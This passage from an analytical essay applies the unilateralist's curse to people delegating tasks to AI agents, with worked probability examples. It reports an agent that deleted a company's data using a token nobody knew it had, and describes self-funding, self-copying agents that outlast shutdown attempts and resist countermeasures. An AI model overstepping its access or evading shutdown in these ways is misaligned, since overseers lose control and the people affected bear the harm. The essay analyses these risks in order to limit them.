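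Trading resembles the curse because the most optimistic trader buys. Suppose three users' agents make sealed bids for a van worth $10,000, and each bids its own estimate of $9,000, $10,000 or $11,500. The third agent wins and overpays by $1,500, which is the winner's curse. Its user bears the loss, the seller gains the $1,500, and the other two users lose nothing. The decision would be less private if the user were trading with borrowed money, because a lender could lose some of it.

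### An employer's database

An employee who lets an agent maintain a database risks her employer's data and its customers' records. An accidental deletion by the agent is a spillover, but several employees with the same access can also produce the curse on a small scale.

Suppose six engineers can each tell an agent to delete ten years of old records. Deleting them would save storage costs but do slightly more harm than good, because customers occasionally need the records. All six want what is best for the company and its customers, and each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly deciding to delete the records. There is a 64.5% chance that at least one of them makes this mistake.

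Their employer can remove this effect by putting one person in charge of deletions, which brings the chance back down to 15.9%. Bostrom and colleagues would have actors defer to existing institutions, and a company's approval rules are one of these. They suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," under which the engineers can still favor the deletion and argue for it.

The rule can't prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because Crane's agent found a token that nobody there knew could delete data. Restricting the token would have helped, but asking a second engineer for an opinion would not have, because no engineer had judged the deletion worthwhile.

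### Writing about named people

When an agent invents an accusation against a neighbour, the harm comes from a new claim rather than from information others were withholding. A second agent that invents a different accusation harms the neighbour further. Each user is therefore responsible for a separate spillover, however many others publish.

As an example involving true information, Bostrom and colleagues describe journalists who know the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not charged. Publishing the name might serve the public interest or prejudice a trial, and one outlet is enough to make it public.

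Suppose eight volunteers run local newsletters with agents that write and publish the news, and all eight agents have access to the name. If one volunteer decides that readers have a right to know it and tells her agent to publish it, her decision fits the curse's conditions quite well. As with the prize committee, an accidental disclosure by her agent would not fit them.

The first publication also rarely does all the harm. If a newsletter with 30 readers names a suspect, the name may spread no further, but a national newspaper that later prints it could harm the suspect for life. Later editors' decisions therefore still matter, and H(2) can be much larger than H(1).

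Publishers have sometimes dealt with this problem together. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues note that these procedures had no legal force but may have helped. The volunteers could similarly agree that none of their agents will name a suspect before charges are filed. If each volunteer put this rule in her agent's settings, it would also prevent many of the accidental disclosures.

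### A secret in twelve inboxes

Suppose twelve members of a group share a secret they have discussed by email. Each would save time worth $100 by giving an agent access to her mail. Each agent with access has an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret. A leak would cost every member $2,000, no matter how many agents leaked it.

A member who grants access when nobody else has adds $40 to her own expected loss, so her expected net gain is $60. But the same 2% risk adds $440 to the other eleven members' combined expected loss.

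| Members who grant access | Chance of a leak | Expected loss for each member | Net result for a member who grants access | Net result for a member who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | 2% | $40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| 6 | 11.4% | $228 | −$128 | −$228 |
| 12 | 21.5% | $431 | −$331 | – |

If all twelve grant access, each member gains $100 but has an expected loss of about $430. Yet no member can do better by refusing. If the other eleven have granted access, refusing would cut her expected loss by only $32 and cost her the $100.

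Every member in this example knows the 2% figure and how much harm a leak would do. Each would still grant access after the most thorough discussion of the risk, because the benefit goes to that member while the whole group shares the risk. Since nobody has misjudged anything, this is not a case of the unilateralist's curse.

The members would all vote for a ban, since each would be $331 better off if everyone obeyed it. But each would gain $60 by breaking it alone, and the others can't see her settings. A $440 charge on each member who grants access would work better in principle, because it would make her pay for the expected harm to the others. Even a little concern for one another would be enough, since a member who valued another member's dollar at more than about 14 cents of her own would decline to grant access without any charge.

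The group could also lower the average risk from each grant, perhaps by a lot, by keeping the secret in a folder that most of the agents couldn't read. If that risk fell below about 0.4%, all twelve members would be better off granting access than refusing it.

Another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples shows when a leak would be a case of the curse. A sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player tells the coach about it to make the party more fun, but misjudges the effect.

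### A booking that one agent can block

Suppose eight friends want to rent a house, and the booking goes through only if all eight of their agents accept it. If each friend judges whether the trip would be good for the group, the most pessimistic one determines whether they book. For a trip worth +1 in the model, each friend has an 84.1% chance of correctly judging it worthwhile, but the chance that all eight do is 25%.

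If six of the eight acceptances were enough, the chance would rise to 88%. That rule suits decisions about which house to rent better than decisions about who must pay. A friend who can't afford the trip isn't making a mistake when her agent declines, and the other seven shouldn't be able to spend her money.

An agent can also block the booking by missing the deadline, even if nobody judges the booking a bad idea. If each of the eight has an independent 5% chance of missing it, the booking fails about a third of the time. The friends can reduce this weakest-link problem by asking for a later deadline.

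In this case, granting autonomy may help the group. If the owner holds the house for six hours and one friend checks her phone only in the evening, the group could lose the house while her agent waits for her approval. She could avoid this by letting her agent accept any house below an agreed price on an agreed weekend. Requiring her approval would protect her from a bad booking, but most of the harm from losing the house would fall on the other seven.

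### An agent that funds and copies itself

Most agents stop when somebody switches them off, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how that could change. At first, an agent depends on a person for its accounts and computing power, and halts when she withdraws them. If it earned enough to cover its own costs, it would no longer need her money, but the company hosting it could still shut it down. If it could also start copies of itself elsewhere, it would persist as long as new copies appeared faster than people removed them. The paper calls an agent fully self-sovereign if it could also change its methods in response to countermeasures.

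Releasing such an agent comes closest to meeting the curse's conditions. One release could be enough, whoever made it, and the refusals of everyone else who could have done it would protect nobody. The release would also be hard to reverse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere the copies were running. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible "point of no return", after which people could not regain control.

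The people able to release an autonomous agent may also judge it differently. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to want profit and others to release an agent as an open-ended experiment, as the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web did. The curse applies only to developers who sincerely expect to benefit everyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training often fails to capture exactly what developers intend, even when an agent's purpose is benign, so these developers could still cause harm.

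The chance that someone releases such an agent depends heavily on how many people are able to. If 100 people could and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 2%. With 10,000 people, it is 86%. Suppose half of each person's chance came from honest misjudgement and half from greed or malice. Eliminating all the honest mistakes among the 10,000 would only reduce the figure to 63%, so deliberation and voting couldn't be the main defence.

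A vote could also go wrong if only those able to act took part. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people lack the ability to undertake an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A vote among only those who could release a self-copying agent would therefore leave out many of the people who had decided never to build one.

How well delegation fits the curse's conditions still depends on the agent's design. Qu and colleagues note that a developer who kept all the copies' funds in a shared account could hinder the copies by withdrawing the money. One release also wouldn't determine the outcome for everyone if a host could remove every copy within an hour.

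In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, partly because agents struggled to earn money. They expected this obstacle to shrink as models became more efficient and computing got cheaper, and noted that an agent would need to be profitable in only a few kinds of work. Syzov (2026), in *The Biggest Obstacle to AI's Development Is Paying for Computing*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, reported that in May the non-profit Palisade Research demonstrated an AI system carrying out every step of copying itself.

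Syzov adds that the difficulty of finding and paying for computing power may now limit such agents, and that engineers have so far contained the harm from rogue agents by switching off the models. As long as engineers can do that, a single release is more like an accident whose harm others can limit than a decision on everyone's behalf.

Some developers are trying to remove these limits. *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026) describes Conway, a project to let agents make payments, copy themselves and fund their successors without human permission. Its promoters say that fixed "constitutions" would restrain the agents, but Tews and Kolpakov ask what would enforce a constitution after an agent had rewritten its own code. They also point out that no statute settles who is liable if an agent funds another agent that does harm.

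### Rare catastrophes and resilient institutions

Only one of the seven delegations closely matches the curse's conditions, and few users will ever consider it. People who worry about catastrophic risk can reply that counting delegations doesn't measure their importance, because a very rare event can account for most of the expected harm.

Suppose users make a billion ordinary delegations a year, each with an expected cost to other people of $1. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that somebody releases an agent that nobody can stop, causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost is $1 billion a year from the ordinary delegations and $5 billion a year from the release, so five-sixths of the expected harm comes from an event that doesn't happen in most decades.

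Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes catastrophe modelling as concerned with heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme events dominate the total risk. Such events are much more likely under these distributions than under a bell curve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a very severe but unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one. Qu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to self-sovereign agents, comparing them to early malware and networks of hijacked computers, which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

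A good safety record with small errors would not refute this view. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year. On those estimates, incidents roughly quadrupled over the two years while use grew about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

Over a similar period, the largest losses seem to have grown. The report contrasts a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit against Google over invented claims in its AI search results and lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the report, rare, severe events could come to account for most expected losses if people make little effort to control them. Its forecast is that private insurers would cover almost none of the damage from catastrophes costing more than $50 billion, so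 the victims couldn't count on compensation.

This evidence supports the possibility of a heavy tail better than it supports any particular estimate of one. The report describes its incident data as noisy, and neither the chatbot nor the search feature was an agent acting with a user's permissions. The calculation with the trillion-dollar loss also depends heavily on the 1 in 200 chance, a probability nobody has measured. At 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe and the ordinary delegations would have equal expected costs, and at 1 in 10,000 the catastrophe would account for 9% of the total.

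Others think that what one agent can do depends mainly on the society around it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They see institutions as an important source of stability. They favour a broad range of defences centred on resilience, and count making models behave as intended as only one of these.

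This view challenges the claim that one rash user can determine the outcome by granting her agent autonomy. To cause a disaster, the agent would usually have to get past banks, hosting companies, security teams and many others, any of whom might stop it or repair the damage.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they do, someone will probably act rashly eventually, and defences have to work after that happens. Suppose twenty actors each have a 15.9% chance of wrongly attempting something harmful. Without defences, the harm happens 96.8% of the time. If defences independently stop 90% of attempts, it happens about 27% of the time, even though the actors' judgement hasn't improved. Resilience can therefore protect people from malicious actors as well as mistaken ones, which the principle of conformity can't do.

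The defences need to fail independently, however. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, one in 1,000 gets through. If there is also a 1% chance that a common flaw disables all three, about 11 in 1,000 get through.

Institutions may also adopt agents faster than they learn to manage them. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can protect it against the risks. A power company that depends on agents could be less able to contain another agent's mistake.

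Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that safety concerns and regulation already slow the use of AI in high-stakes work. The AI Futures Project replies that individuals can bypass their institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure shows how quickly doctors adopted ChatGPT, but not that patients were harmed or that hospitals failed to catch mistakes.

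Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and say that institutions need serious reform, so their view supports building defences more than it supports assuming that existing ones will stop a self-copying agent. Qu and colleagues think that control by hosts and governments would make such agents rarer but wouldn't prevent them altogether. Making them rarer would still be worthwhile if the remaining ones were also easier to remove, but much less so if a single agent could cause a catastrophe.

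For most delegations the resilience view is more persuasive, because banks can reverse payments, companies can restore backups and users can switch their agents off. It is weakest for agents that people can't switch off, where the argument from rare catastrophes is strongest. But even if such agents account for most of the expected harm, letting strangers vote on who may automate an inbox would do almost nothing to prevent it. Restricting the release of self-copying agents and keeping the ability to shut them down would do much more.
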